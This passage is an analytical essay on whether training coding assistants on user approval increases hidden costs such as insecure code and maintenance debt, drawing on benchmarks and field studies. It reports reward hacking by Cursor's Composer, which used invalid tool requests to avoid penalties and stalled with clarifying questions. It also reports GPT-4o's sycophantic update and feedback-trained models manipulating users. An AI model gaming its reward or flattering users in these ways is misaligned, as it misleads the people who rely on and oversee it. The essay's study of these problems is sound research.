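Endor Labs, which has a commercial interest in code security, has run the benchmark on newer models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, using requests that didn't mention security. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

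| Source and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol with a reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

The top two rows use the same benchmark but different agent software, and the bottom two use another benchmark that is weighted towards difficult cases. The reminder, a single sentence asking for secure code, raised the share of code that both worked and was secure by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models tested and by about one point for the fourth. The models were therefore able to provide some of the missing security, and omitted it because the prompt hadn't asked for it.

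Wu and colleagues suggest that current agents write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, possibly because developers mainly train them to pass tests. They did not compare agents trained in different ways, so their results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

Existing code also affects how often coding agents introduce vulnerabilities. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability in 91% of attempts when that code was secure, but in 42% when it was insecure. The other agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did much worse when it was insecure. In a separate test on web applications, insecure neighbouring programs reduced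 the share of correct and secure code by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

Agents can therefore copy an approved vulnerability into later patches. If Patch A's password check is insecure, its five copies give a later agent five bad examples. Vulnerabilities in the same project can share a cause in this way, so a hundred patches to one shop are weaker evidence than one patch to each of a hundred shops.

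The rate of security flaws found in public AI-written code depends on what researchers count. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 public files attributed to AI. Python had the highest rate, with a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng audited 200 publicly deployed applications written almost entirely by AI and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them.

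The two figures are compatible because an application contains many files. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a weakness, an application with 20 files would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. But neither figure is enough to conclude that AI made the software less secure, because that would require a comparison with similar software written by people.

Amplifying reports that Claude Code and Codex both met about 84% of the basic security requirements in 12 sessions building an ordinary web application. That is much better than expected from the benchmark scores, but an application that misses one requirement in six could still be easy to attack.

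### From vulnerabilities to breaches

If nine in ten applications have a vulnerability, the defect is hardly rare. What may be rare is the breach that would reveal it to the owner. The two are related by

chance of a breach = share of applications that are vulnerable × chance that attackers breach a vulnerable one

The first number is Deng and colleagues' figure, 0.91, for their type of application. Patch A's risk would then be 1% only if attackers breached about one vulnerable application in 90. If they breached one in 1,000, the expected cost would be about 4, and if they breached one in five, it would be about 730. An owner in a hurry might reasonably accept the risk at the lower rate, but the shop should not open at the higher one. The owner cannot learn from code audits which rate applies.

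No source discussed here gives a reliable breach rate for AI-written software. Victims may not notice a breach or may keep it secret, and they may not know whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) collected examples of failures in deployed applications but stopped adding them once they had established a pattern. They say their examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

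Public records of vulnerabilities don't reliably show how many come from AI-written code either. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. That ratio, about one in 600, doesn't measure AI's share of vulnerabilities, because the researchers couldn't detect AI involvement in the other cases, as one of them, Hanqing Zhao, explains in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. He estimates the real number at five to ten times what they detect.

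The monthly count of published vulnerabilities linked to AI-generated code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code, more people looking for faults and better detection of AI involvement could all have contributed. Researchers often find and report a vulnerability before any attacker uses it, so the count doesn't measure breaches.

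### What security tests can settle

Developers can address the sampling problem by attacking the code themselves, in a safe copy, before anyone approves it. If one patch in five has a certain security hole and a test reliably detects it, testing 14 patches has a 96% chance of revealing it. Finding it by waiting for breaches could require following hundreds of patches for years. Developers can also include these tests in the reward, so that an insecure Patch A no longer earns the same 1.0 as a secure Patch B.

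Security tests work well for known kinds of flaw with a visible effect, such as a program reading memory that it shouldn't. But as Sun and colleagues point out, a test can prove that a vulnerability exists but can't rule one out. The rule of three doesn't help much here, because testing 3,000 random inputs shows only how the program handles random inputs, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately.

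Some defects depend on a rule that nobody has written down. For example, nobody can tell from a shop's code alone which employees are allowed to see a customer's address. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety both worked and were secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks where the risk was exposing information. Wu and colleagues could test for these faults because they started from known vulnerabilities and the fixes for them. A new shop has neither, so the owner would have to decide who may see the address before anybody could write the test.

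Other defects lie outside the code. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak involving Claude Code in which every line of the application was correct and the fault was in the packaging settings. Developers can test the finished package too, if they think to do it. AI critics that look for vulnerabilities may suggest checks that people would have overlooked.

Tests at delivery cannot detect a flaw that a later library update will introduce, or one that depends on an undiscovered method of attack. They also cannot measure how likely criminals are to target this shop. To estimate that, the owner needs records of actual breaches at similar businesses, including those the victims would rather not publish.

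## Does training on approval make hidden costs larger?

If an approval signal contains no information about breaches, training on it doesn't directly push an assistant toward safer or more dangerous code. Whether the training makes breaches more likely depends on what else changes as the assistant earns more approval.

### Ignoring a cost and increasing it

Suppose an assistant duplicates the password check in 30% of its login pages before it is trained on approval. Approvers never look for duplication, so they don't reward or punish it directly. But pages with the duplicated check may still score higher or lower on average because of other features they tend to have.

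In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, training makes each output more or less likely according to its score. If all duplicated patches get one score and all tidy patches another, the result is

new odds of duplication = old odds × e^(λ × score gap)

where λ measures how strongly training pursues the score. With λ = 1, the same inattentive approvers can produce three different results.

| Score of duplicated patches compared with tidy ones | Share duplicated after training |
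|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 54% |
| The same | 30% |
| 1 point lower | 14% |

The top row would apply if assistants tended to copy code in order to fit in more visible options. The bottom row would apply if tidy patches also had fewer faults that an approver would notice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training is weak, the change in how often a flaw appears is approximately λ times the covariance between the flaw and the score. The covariance is positive if, among the outputs the model was already producing, flawed ones tended to score higher. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, which often scored higher than correction in their experiments. Such gaps changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

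Training on approval could make a flaw rarer at first, then more common as the training gets stronger. This can happen when a few flawed outputs have extremely high scores. They hardly affect the average score of flawed outputs, but they count for more as the training strength λ grows.

Under the formula, a small rise in the probability of a rare loss can greatly increase the expected loss. If 1% of an assistant's patches lead to a breach and those patches score one point higher than the rest, training raises the share of patches that lead to a breach to 2.7%. With a loss of 4,000 per breach, the expected loss per patch rises from 40 to 107.

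Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. A developer could penalise duplicated code in the same way, because a program can detect it, but can't yet penalise flaws that nobody can recognise at delivery.

### Ten units of effort

Hidden flaws can also increase because effort spent on winning approval can't be spent on robustness. This is a common way for Goodhart's law to take effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

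Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort for each patch and divides them between visible quality v and hidden robustness h:

true value = √v + √h, where v + h = 10

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Moving a little effort from h to v adds 1/(2√v) per unit and loses 1/(2√h), so it raises the total only while v is smaller than h. The best split is therefore 5 and 5, worth 4.47. If training rewards v alone, every unit moved to v increases the reward, and the assistant ends up with v = 10 and h = 0, worth 3.16.

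An assistant that starts with v = 2 and h = 8 produces patches worth 4.24. Training on visible quality raises their value to 4.47 at the even split, then lowers it to 4.24 at v = 8 and finally to 3.16. Robustness falls from the first step, but early in training the shift leaves users better off. An increase in hidden costs therefore does not by itself show that training has done more harm than good.

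The approver can prevent most of the loss without seeing everything. Suppose the reward is √v + k√h, where k is the weight on hidden robustness, perhaps from a security test or a careful reviewer. The assistant then puts 10k²/(1 + k²) units into robustness.

| Weight on robustness (k) | Visible quality | Hidden robustness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
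| 0.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.72 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Giving robustness half its proper weight recovers more than four-fifths of the loss. This assumes the first units of robustness are the most valuable, as they are when basic precautions stop most attacks. A precaution that works only when it is complete would need more weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more general results in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum. If the system keeps optimising and reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its minimum. The 10-unit example is one such case, and its loss is limited because robustness can't fall below zero.

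The paper's main theorem says the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. Any change to the world, pushed far enough, must become either impossible or bad, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to get bad enough before it reaches its minimum. An assistant that only fails to add protection to a login page does limited damage, but one that can also switch off the shop's existing protections because they slow the page down comes closer to meeting the second condition.

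Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the system can keep improving things if the person keeps switching its goal to the attributes that currently matter most. The proof assumes that the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react, and that the person can see the current state of every attribute. Frequent updates, such as Cursor's five-hourly releases, don't by themselves meet the last condition, because the owner of a new login page can't see next year's repairs.

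A later proof, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), adapts an economic model of employees with several tasks. It concludes from five assumptions that any optimised AI agent will put less effort than is ideal into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whether developers use RLHF or another method. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent puts less effort into them than it did before training. For example, an assistant with v = 9 and h = 1 before any training on approval already neglects robustness.

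The effort model also leaves out skills that improve both the visible and hidden qualities of the work. If learning to write clear code makes a login page work better and also makes it safer, then rewarding pages that work better will also improve their safety. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is roughly how current agents get what security they have. The proofs show how training on approval can increase hidden costs, but finding out how often it does requires measurement.

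### Higher scores and worse answers

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this kind of decline. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised an assistant against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

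In one method, called best-of-n, the assistant writes n answers and delivers the one with the highest score. The gold score followed

gain in gold score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

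Random error in the scores doesn't easily explain the decline. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring answers then favors quality and lucky errors equally, so quality still rises, but by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different distribution or be related to what makes an answer bad.

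More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how much KL divergence the developer allows. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%. It also gives developers a way to decide when to stop, because allowing K to grow faster than log M risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

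Both experiments are limited as evidence about hidden costs because the gold model scores the text of an answer, much as an annotator does, and has no information about what happened to people who used it. The experiments therefore measure the gap between a learned score and the approval it imitates, but not the gap between approval and consequences, which would remain even if the reward model predicted every annotator perfectly. Stopping optimization when approval peaks could still be too late for robustness, which in the effort example had been falling from the start.

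OpenAI's penalty for moving too far from the original model addresses the first gap, but not always successfully. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it worked like stopping training early and gave no measurably better trade-off. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not very rare.

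Suppose one output in a million has a score that is too high by a million. If the assistant starts producing such an output once in every thousand answers, its average score rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers, so the penalty barely increases. The other 999 answers can stay the same, and users gain nothing from the higher average.

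If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the penalty allows quality to rise. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Cursor's simplified reward for an accepted suggestion, for example, never exceeds 0.75. But the bound doesn't limit the damage, because a suggestion that earns 0.75 can still contain the fault that later costs the shop 4,000.

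### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a controlled comparison. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a message with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

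| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Lower still | Lower by a similar amount |

All changes are relative to the version with no weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users, so the weight very likely caused the extra hearts. The models' tone became more positive and "bubbly". When the weight was too high, a model learned to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

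Han and colleagues' explanation for the losses resembles the effort model. When more of the training is aimed at earning hearts, less is aimed at helpfulness and safety. The heart model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Removing some of these refusals from its data made little difference.

Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts. Pursuing approval therefore had side effects even though the reward model predicted approval accurately.

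The comparison measures the cost less well than the benefit. The helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models, which had learned from annotators' judgements, so the experiment shows one kind of approval displacing another. It doesn't show whether anyone received advice that later harmed them. Liang and colleagues measured outcomes in their simulated shop, but no other reward restrained their chatbot.

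*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on feedback from simulated users can produce harmful behaviour targeted at particular users. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take highly harmful actions happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. The training could have caused those cases, but a handful of incidents can't establish that.

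OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known example from a major product. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

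Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet and released the update because users had responded well. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to get it, because flattery that earns reward in training will also win approval in the trial.

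OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see from early use, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback, broadly defined, helped both cause and expose the problem. But flattery is comparatively easy to notice because every user can read it. Two days of monitoring would not have revealed code that becomes difficult to change after a year.

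OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It had also announced that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Because the update changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What coding assistants learn from acceptance

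When Cursor trained Composer on users' reactions within the hour, slightly more of its edits stayed in the code. Jackson and colleagues also report 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and 10.3% less delay. The increase in lasting edits is mild evidence against an immediate decline in code quality, because their share should have fallen if approval had only taught Composer to write attractive code that people soon had to remove.

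Composer also found two ways to game the reward, one of which used invalid requests. Composer has to make a request in the correct format to read a file or run a command. The team originally discarded training examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid request when it was likely to fail a task. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

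Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, and without a correction the share of replies that edited any code would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model is trained on real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done will object. Each attempt to cheat therefore reveals a flaw in the training system. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

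This argument is persuasive for faults that obstruct a user within the hour, such as endless questions. It doesn't cover a fault that leaves the user satisfied, because nobody reports it. The argument's "if" also assumes away most of the problem. A shop owner wants a page that will still be safe next year, and the owner's reaction within an hour doesn't show whether it will be.

Cursor's Tab feature shows how precisely a model can adapt to its training signal. Jain and two colleagues report that training on accepted and rejected suggestions led Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions than before. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want, which is a real benefit and the one the training rewarded.

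According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot, which suggests code as people type, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, meaning accepted text that stays in the programmer's final code.

An invented example shows why the two can disagree. Each assistant makes ten suggestions.

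| | Short suggestions | Long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in each | 5 | 60 |
| Accepted | 9 | 5 |
| Accepted and kept | 9 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 50% |
| Retained characters | 45 | 240 |

GitHub reports that its new model produced 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting retained characters should discourage suggestions that people accept and then delete, but GitHub doesn't say how long the text has to stay. It also creates an incentive to write longer code. If Patch A's five copies of the password check all remain in the project, they contribute five times as many characters as a single copy. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the model filled its suggestions with too many comments until GitHub penalised them. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this.

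Approval can also shape a model that never receives it as a reward. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub describes a related feature trained using grades from a large AI model. The company then tests promising versions on users and compares how often they accept or hide the suggestions. Over one summer it tried nearly thirty candidates without finding one good enough to release. The version it chose in November had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate and a 25.6% lower hide rate.

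Choosing the model version whose outputs users accept most often is a form of best-of-n selection, so it can favour hidden flaws in the same way as training. The selection pressure is probably much weaker, because the company chooses among a few dozen models rather than adjusting one after every batch of clicks.

Jamie Twiss made a stronger claim about coding assistants in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He argued that training on whether users accept code produces silent failures, in which a program runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. His explanation is plausible, since a wrong number may not prompt the immediate rejection that a visible error does, but it is best treated as a conjecture. Twiss based it on a small test of finished models, which can find silent failures but can't show that training on acceptance caused them, because the models also differ in their data,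 size and other rewards.

Some evidence also suggests that training on approval may not make hidden costs larger. In Sharma and colleagues' test, choosing answers with a preference-trained reward model hardly changed how many were disempowering, so the model seems to have neither favored nor penalized such answers much. Flaws in how Wen and colleagues trained their models may explain much of the increase they found in wrong answers that people approve.

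### A comparison that would measure the increase

A developer could measure how much training on approval adds to hidden costs by extending Han and colleagues' design to code. The developer would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same tests and for the same length of time, varying only the weight on users' acceptance. One copy must have a weight of zero as a baseline, because any long training may change how a model writes code.

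The developer would then measure costs that played no part in the reward. Every copy would build the same features, and hidden security tests would look for holes. Programmers who didn't know which copy had written the code would make a fixed set of changes to it, and the time they took would measure its upkeep. If H(w) is the average hidden cost at weight w, then

increase caused by approval = H(w) − H(0)

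cost that approval merely fails to remove = H(0) − lowest achievable cost

A developer who found a large increase would have a reason to reduce the weight on acceptance. If nearly all of the cost existed at a weight of zero, reducing the weight would achieve little, and adding security tests or better reviewers would be a better use of money.

Suppose 20% of the features from the zero-weight copy have a security hole. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the developer would need about 1,100 features from each copy. Automatic tests could check them. The developer should also repeat the training several times at each weight, because a single run could produce a model that writes less secure code for reasons unrelated to approval. Testing each copy at several points during training would show whether hidden costs rise from the start or only after approval has stopped bringing real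 improvements.

Measuring upkeep would be the expensive part because it takes people's time. A company such as Cursor or GitHub could reduce the cost by tracking the code its trial users keep, with their consent, and recording how often someone has to repair it over the following year.

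## How large the later costs of approved code have proved to be

In the login example, maintenance costs 60 for Patch A and 15 for Patch B. If the real gap between careless and careful code were much smaller, developers would gain little from waiting for consequences or paying for longer reviews. Several teams have tracked AI-written code after programmers accepted it into real projects, and one has timed the people who later changed it. None of them compared assistants with more and less training on approval, so their results show the later costs of approved code but not how much of those costs the training causes.

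### Problems that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits that openly named an AI assistant as author or co-author. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub projects and covered five assistants, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor. They ran static analysis, which automatically checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, on each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed. Then they looked for the same warning in the project's latest version.

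Only about 9% of the commits introduced warnings, but those that did averaged 17.5 each. Code smells, which make code harder to understand or change without stopping it from working, accounted for 89.3% of the warnings. Another 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, such as using an undefined variable, and 4.7% concerned security. Of the warnings the team could track, 22.7% were still there.

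| Time since the commit | Warnings still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If programmers removed warnings at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest warnings would remain than of the newest. The flat figures suggest that programmers fix most problems early and leave the rest. But each row covers different projects and different versions of the assistants, so the table doesn't follow one batch of code as it ages.

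Some of these problems clearly took up somebody's time. In the open-source project Firecrawl, the assistant Devin wrote code that used a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Other problems may never matter. There is about one surviving warning for every three commits, so if each eventually took ten minutes to deal with (an invented figure), that would add three and a half minutes of work per commit.

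Liu and colleagues checked 99 warnings by hand and judged about 86% of them to be real problems, though some of these could still be minor. Their method was also wrong about whether a warning had survived in about 15% of cases, and it counted a warning as resolved if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file.

AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The checks could easily miss the debt in Patch A because the team analysed each changed file separately, and five files that contain the same password check may each look fine.

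### Comparisons with code written by people

The survival rate of 22.7% doesn't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human-written ones because programmers often use AI without recording it, so a supposedly human group would include an unknown amount of AI work. They cite older research in which code smells in human-written software also persisted for a long time.

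In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people, from the same 100 projects and the same period. They collected every later change up to the end of January 2026, and each file had at least six months of history.

| | AI-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 1,543 | 1,695 |
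| of which bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| of which new features | 336 | 256 |
| Share of changes made by people | 83% | 93% |

The AI-written files needed 36% fewer bug fixes, and their later changes tended to affect a smaller part of the file. This counts against the idea that AI-written code usually needs a lot of repair within months. But files also go unrepaired when nobody uses them, and Sawada and colleagues point out that programmers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or may give AI the less important files to write. They also suspect that some of the features added later should have been in the first version. The number of changes also doesn't measure how many hours each one took.

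A comparison of whole projects gives a less favourable picture. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, identified by a settings file, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used the projects without Cursor to estimate how the adopters would have developed without it, then compared that estimate with what happened.

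Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and then the gain disappeared. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and stayed up. Complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, also rose and stayed up. The increase was 42% in the paper's main results but 25% in its discussion. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

Most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from the projects containing more code. After adjusting for size, the team found no detectable effect on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The 9% figure is better for judging whether AI writes more tangled code than people do. But whoever pays for a project's upkeep has to deal with the full 42% increase in complexity, though the additional code is presumably useful too.

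Many programmers on the comparison projects probably used other AI assistants, and 382 of the adopters showed signs of using them too. The effects were larger among adopters with no such signs, so the study may understate the difference between using AI and not using it. But a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to start something ambitious, and matching projects on their past activity can't fully rule that out.

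He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later work, holding other factors constant:

next month's lines added = usual lines added × (relative complexity)^−0.718

Complexity 42% above normal would reduce output by 22%, and complexity 9% above normal by 6%. The team says doubling complexity would reduce output by 64.5%, but its coefficient implies 39%. Lines added are a crude measure of progress, since a programmer who spends a month simplifying code may add very few. The team calculates that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the speed gained from Cursor. It therefore doubts that technical debt alone explains why the gain vanished so quickly, and thinks many programmers became frustrated and used Cursor less.

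### How long the next change takes

The most direct way to measure a later cost is to ask another programmer to change the code and time the work. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a small Java recipe website, about half of them with AI, producing 76 solutions. In the second, 75 other programmers each received one of these solutions at random, without knowing its author, and added another feature without AI.

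| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| How productive people felt (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result is good evidence against a very large penalty for changing AI-written code, at least in a program like this one. It is still quite consistent with a moderate penalty, because the 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A second analysis, which adjusted for the first programmer's skill, estimated that later work on code by habitual AI users took 12.6% less time, with an interval from 45% less to 33% more.

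The team had wanted 128 people in the second phase. With 75, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. Only the second phase assigned programmers at random. In the first, most worked with or without AI as they preferred, so the two groups were not comparable. For example, those who used AI included more Java beginners.

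The experiment gives another reason not to treat warnings as a measure of extra working time. Programmers who continued from AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the others, yet they did not take longer overall. This may be because the website had only about 2,500 lines and each programmer made a single change. Patch A's duplicated code would also hardly slow down the first programmer to edit the page.

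Whether extra time spent on later changes is acceptable also depends on how much time AI saved at the start. In the first phase, programmers with AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, although they were not a random group. If every later change were as large as the original task and took 33% longer because of AI, one change would use up the saving. If each took 5% longer, six changes would use up nearly all of it. The shop owner who expects to replace the login page within a year could reasonably accept the 33% rate, while a bank that keeps its software for decades might not accept even 5%.

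### How far the evidence narrows the cost

The interval from Borg and colleagues is the closest thing to a measured range for the work of changing AI-written code, which they put between 45% less and 33% more than for other code. Applied to Patch B's maintenance cost of 15, that gives between 8 and 20. If AI also left the owner with 30% more code, and upkeep grew in proportion, the upper figure would be 26. The bug-fix counts from Sawada and colleagues fit the lower part of this range better, and the lasting complexity in the Cursor study fits the upper part. Patch A costs four times as much to maintain as Patch B, but none of these results suggests that the average difference between AI-written code and other code is that large.

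However, an average can hide a minority of very expensive patches. If 89% of patches cost the normal amount and 11% cost four times as much, the average rises by 33%, which is still within the range. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that one patch in nine is as costly to maintain as Patch A. Warnings cluster in about 9% of commits, which makes this kind of pattern plausible but doesn't show that those commits are the expensive ones.

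In the earlier example, carefully reviewing every patch was worthwhile only if more than about 19% of patches were as bad as Patch A. If only 11% are that bad, the owner would do better to carefully review only the patches that already look suspicious.

The range also comes from fairly old tools. Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before programmers commonly handed whole tasks to agents. The projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and Sawada and colleagues' AI-written files date from December 2024 to July 2025. Liu and colleagues studied the newest code, and nearly half of their commits were less than three months old when they checked them in early 2026. Newer models may write cleaner code, but they may also write so much more of it that total upkeep still rises.

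*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would supply the missing human comparison, but it has no results yet. The researchers plan to return old projects to the state they were in before somebody fixed a known issue, have AI agents fix the same issue, and compare the two versions. They will use only fixes from before 2021, to avoid human versions written with AI help, and will also examine whether debt builds up faster over successive releases. The agents may have seen some of those public fixes in training, which would make them look more capable than they are. The comparison also relies on static analysis, so it can show which version has more warnings but not which one takes longer to change.

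Repeating the timed experiment with more people would narrow the range. The second phase would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They should each make a series of changes, since the cost of duplicated code builds up over repeated changes, and some should be allowed to use AI, as most maintainers now can. A large, old program would be a better test than a new website. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, and they found no study designed to test this. If they are right, a single average for the later cost of AI-written code would be misleading, because the owner of a new website and the maintainer of a twenty-year-old library would face quite different costs.

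## Do AI critics find the defects that approvers miss?

A critic model is an AI model that points out faults in an output before a person judges it. For Patch A, it might comment that the same password check appears in five files. The owner's programmer could confirm this in a minute but would need half an hour to find it by reading all the code. The case for critics is that checking a reported fault is usually much easier than finding it.

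In RLHF with a critic, the assistant writes two patches, the critic comments on both, an annotator reads the comments and picks a patch, and the reward model learns from the choice. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer Patch A without comments, but only 40% do after reading about the duplicated code. The reward model would then learn to score A about 0.4 points below B instead of 0.8 points above it. A critic can also help a user or code reviewer when the code is delivered.

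### From flawed summaries to inserted bugs

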